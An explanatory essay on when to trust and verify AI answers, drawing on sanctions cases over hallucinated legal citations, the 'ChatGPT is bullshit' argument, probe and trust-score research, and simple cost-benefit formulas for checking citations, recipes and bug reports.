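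Fluent writing has a similar effect. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions 35% of the time and overlooked the errors in them 39% of the time. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result, citing the study as showing that readers consistently prefer AI explanations, even incorrect ones.

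Knowing that models make mistakes isn't enough to stop lawyers from citing invented cases. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois law firm whose members had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI. One of its partners told the court she had known that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent case law. She had also expected the other partners to review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer didn't think the review included checking the cases. In December 2025 the court sanctioned the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

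### Whether such answers are "bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors because it suggests that the model has misperceived something, when the same process produces its true and false statements. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it.

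Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They draw this distinction in response to the objection that a model has no attitudes and so can't be indifferent in the way a person can.

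This definition may be too broad, since a pocket calculator has no concern for truth either. People trust calculators because their mechanism makes the output depend on the correct answer. The more useful question about a language model is therefore whether something in it makes its output depend on the facts.

The evidence is mixed on whether models know when they are inventing citations. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default unless it recognises the subject, but recognising a subject is only related to knowing about it, not the same thing. Naboulsi trained a probe on the internal activity of one small model to separate its invented citations from its real ones. Given one of each, the probe would identify the invented one about 89% of the time. The network therefore contained a signal related to invention, yet it still produced the invented citations. A probe trained on general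 true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, and Naboulsi warns against concluding that the model knows which ones are fake.

Hicks and colleagues' description fits pretraining well, but it fits less well when developers reward answers that have passed a check. In either case, a user who accepts the description still doesn't know whether the model is wrong once in three answers or once in a thousand.

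### What trust could rest on

One basis for trusting a system is its record on similar questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search real case law before answering. These figures may be out of date for current products, but they give a lawyer a starting point. Charlotin's database can't provide one because it has no count of correct filings.

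A model's track record gives only its average risk of error. Its stated confidence can show which answers are riskier, but only to someone who knows how closely that confidence matches its accuracy on similar questions.

To establish that a particular answer is right, someone has to check it against a source other than the model, such as the official text of a court decision. The model's track record and confidence level are not enough.

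In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) propose a score for cases where no such reference is available. They compare a small "student" model with a larger "expert" model. A student's token counts as correct if it matches the expert's token at the same position, and any token past the end of the expert's answer counts as wrong. A program learns to predict these matches from the student's internal activity, so the expert isn't needed after training. A classifier then combines the predictions with measures such as token probability to estimate whether the whole answer is right.

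Matching what an expert writes can be very different from being correct. For example, suppose the expert writes "17 × 24 = 408", with each number and symbol as one token.

| Student's answer | Tokens that match | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 418 | 4 of 5 | no |
| The product is 408 | 0 of 4 | yes |

If the expert also wrote 418, the first answer would match the expert's perfectly and still be wrong. Ermilova and colleagues acknowledge that the expert is not a source of truth and that their scores do not guarantee accuracy.

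The score can still be useful if it tends to be higher for correct answers. The best test was on short computer programs, because the researchers could run each one to see whether it worked. The new scores added information to the usual confidence measures for programs and medical questions, but the results for mathematics were more mixed. The medical answers were compared with an expert model's response, so agreement is only further evidence that the two responses are similar. The researchers present these results as a way to decide which answers need attention, not as clinical validation.

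Comparing a model's answer with a stronger model's answer can help estimate the chance of an error, especially when the two models make different mistakes. This comparison can't replace checking the answer, because two models trained on similar text may repeat the same false claim.

### When an answer is worth checking

If a check is reliable, it is worth doing when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if someone relies on a wrong answer, and C is the cost of checking. The record and the model's confidence help to estimate p.

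If a brief has 60 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. The loss can be set at $3,000, the median Vaquill found among the US entries for lawyers that gave a dollar amount. Looking up all 60 at a minute each takes an hour, which costs $575 at the rate the judge accepted in the trademark case. The table compares this with a recipe for a chicken dinner, using invented but realistic figures.

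| What to check | p | L | p × L | C | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all 60 cases exist | 45% | $3,000 | about $1,360 | $575 | yes |
| The seasoning in the recipe | 5% | $20 | $1 | $3 | no |
| The safe cooking temperature for the chicken | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | $0.50 | yes |

Checking the citations in the brief is worthwhile unless fewer than about one in 280 is invented. The cook can ignore most possible errors in the recipe, since the worst result is a disappointing meal and tasting the food reveals many of them. The exceptions are errors that could make someone ill, including an ingredient that a guest is allergic to, because the look and taste of the dish may not reveal them.

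The $3,000 figure is rough, since only 158 of the 587 US entries for lawyers gave a dollar amount above $1. Many invented citations may also never come to light. If only one in ten briefs containing an invented case led to a $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty would fall to about $136, and a lawyer who cared only about the penalty would skip the check. But an invented citation also harms the opposing side, the court and the client. Counting that harm makes checking worthwhile at much lower error rates. Fee awards such as the one in the trademark case make the careless lawyer pay for some of it.

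### Imperfect and costly checks

Many checks miss some errors and reject some correct answers. If a check catches a share d of the errors and wrongly rejects a share f of the correct answers, at a cost of W each, it is worth doing when

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × W

Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists, but not whether it supports the argument. In the Illinois case, the other side identified 14 places where a cited case did not support the statement attached to it. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $2,500 for made-up citations and said a manual check would have exposed them instantly. The judge did not count real cases whose holdings the lawyer had misdescribed, which a quick lookup would not have revealed.

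Suppose 10 citations in 100 are bad, five because the case doesn't exist and five because it doesn't support the argument. A lookup removes the first five, leaving five bad ones among 95, or 5.3%. If each bad citation costs $3,000, the remaining risk is about $158 per citation. Reading a decision for 15 minutes at $575 an hour costs $144, so reading is just worthwhile too. (Lawyers in US federal courts can't skip this step in any case, since the rules require them to read the cases they cite.)

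A check is also weaker if it shares the source of the original error. The trademark brief still contained 14 invented cases after three rounds of AI review. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found false quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

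Text from other people isn't necessarily safer. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a lawyer who copied two nonexistent cases from another brief. The opposing lawyers also missed them.

Checks that require an expert can overwhelm the people who do them. Ding and colleagues describe how this happened at cURL, a widely used open-source project that paid for reports of security flaws. A well-written report used to suggest careful work, but people can now produce one with little effort using a language model. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were low-quality AI output, and only around 5% of all reports were valid. At that rate, investigating every report makes sense only if a valid one is worth at least 20 times the effort of investigating one. The project announced the end of its reward programme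 in January 2026, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

When checking every citation isn't practical, checking a random sample can still help. In a brief with 14 invented cases among 60, looking up five at random would reveal at least one invented case 75% of the time, and looking up ten would reveal one 95% of the time. But if only one case in 58 were invented, as the Illinois firm's lead lawyer claimed about its brief, ten lookups would find it only 17% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal that nobody checked a brief, but finding no invented cases in the sample is weak evidence that the rest of the brief doesn't contain one.
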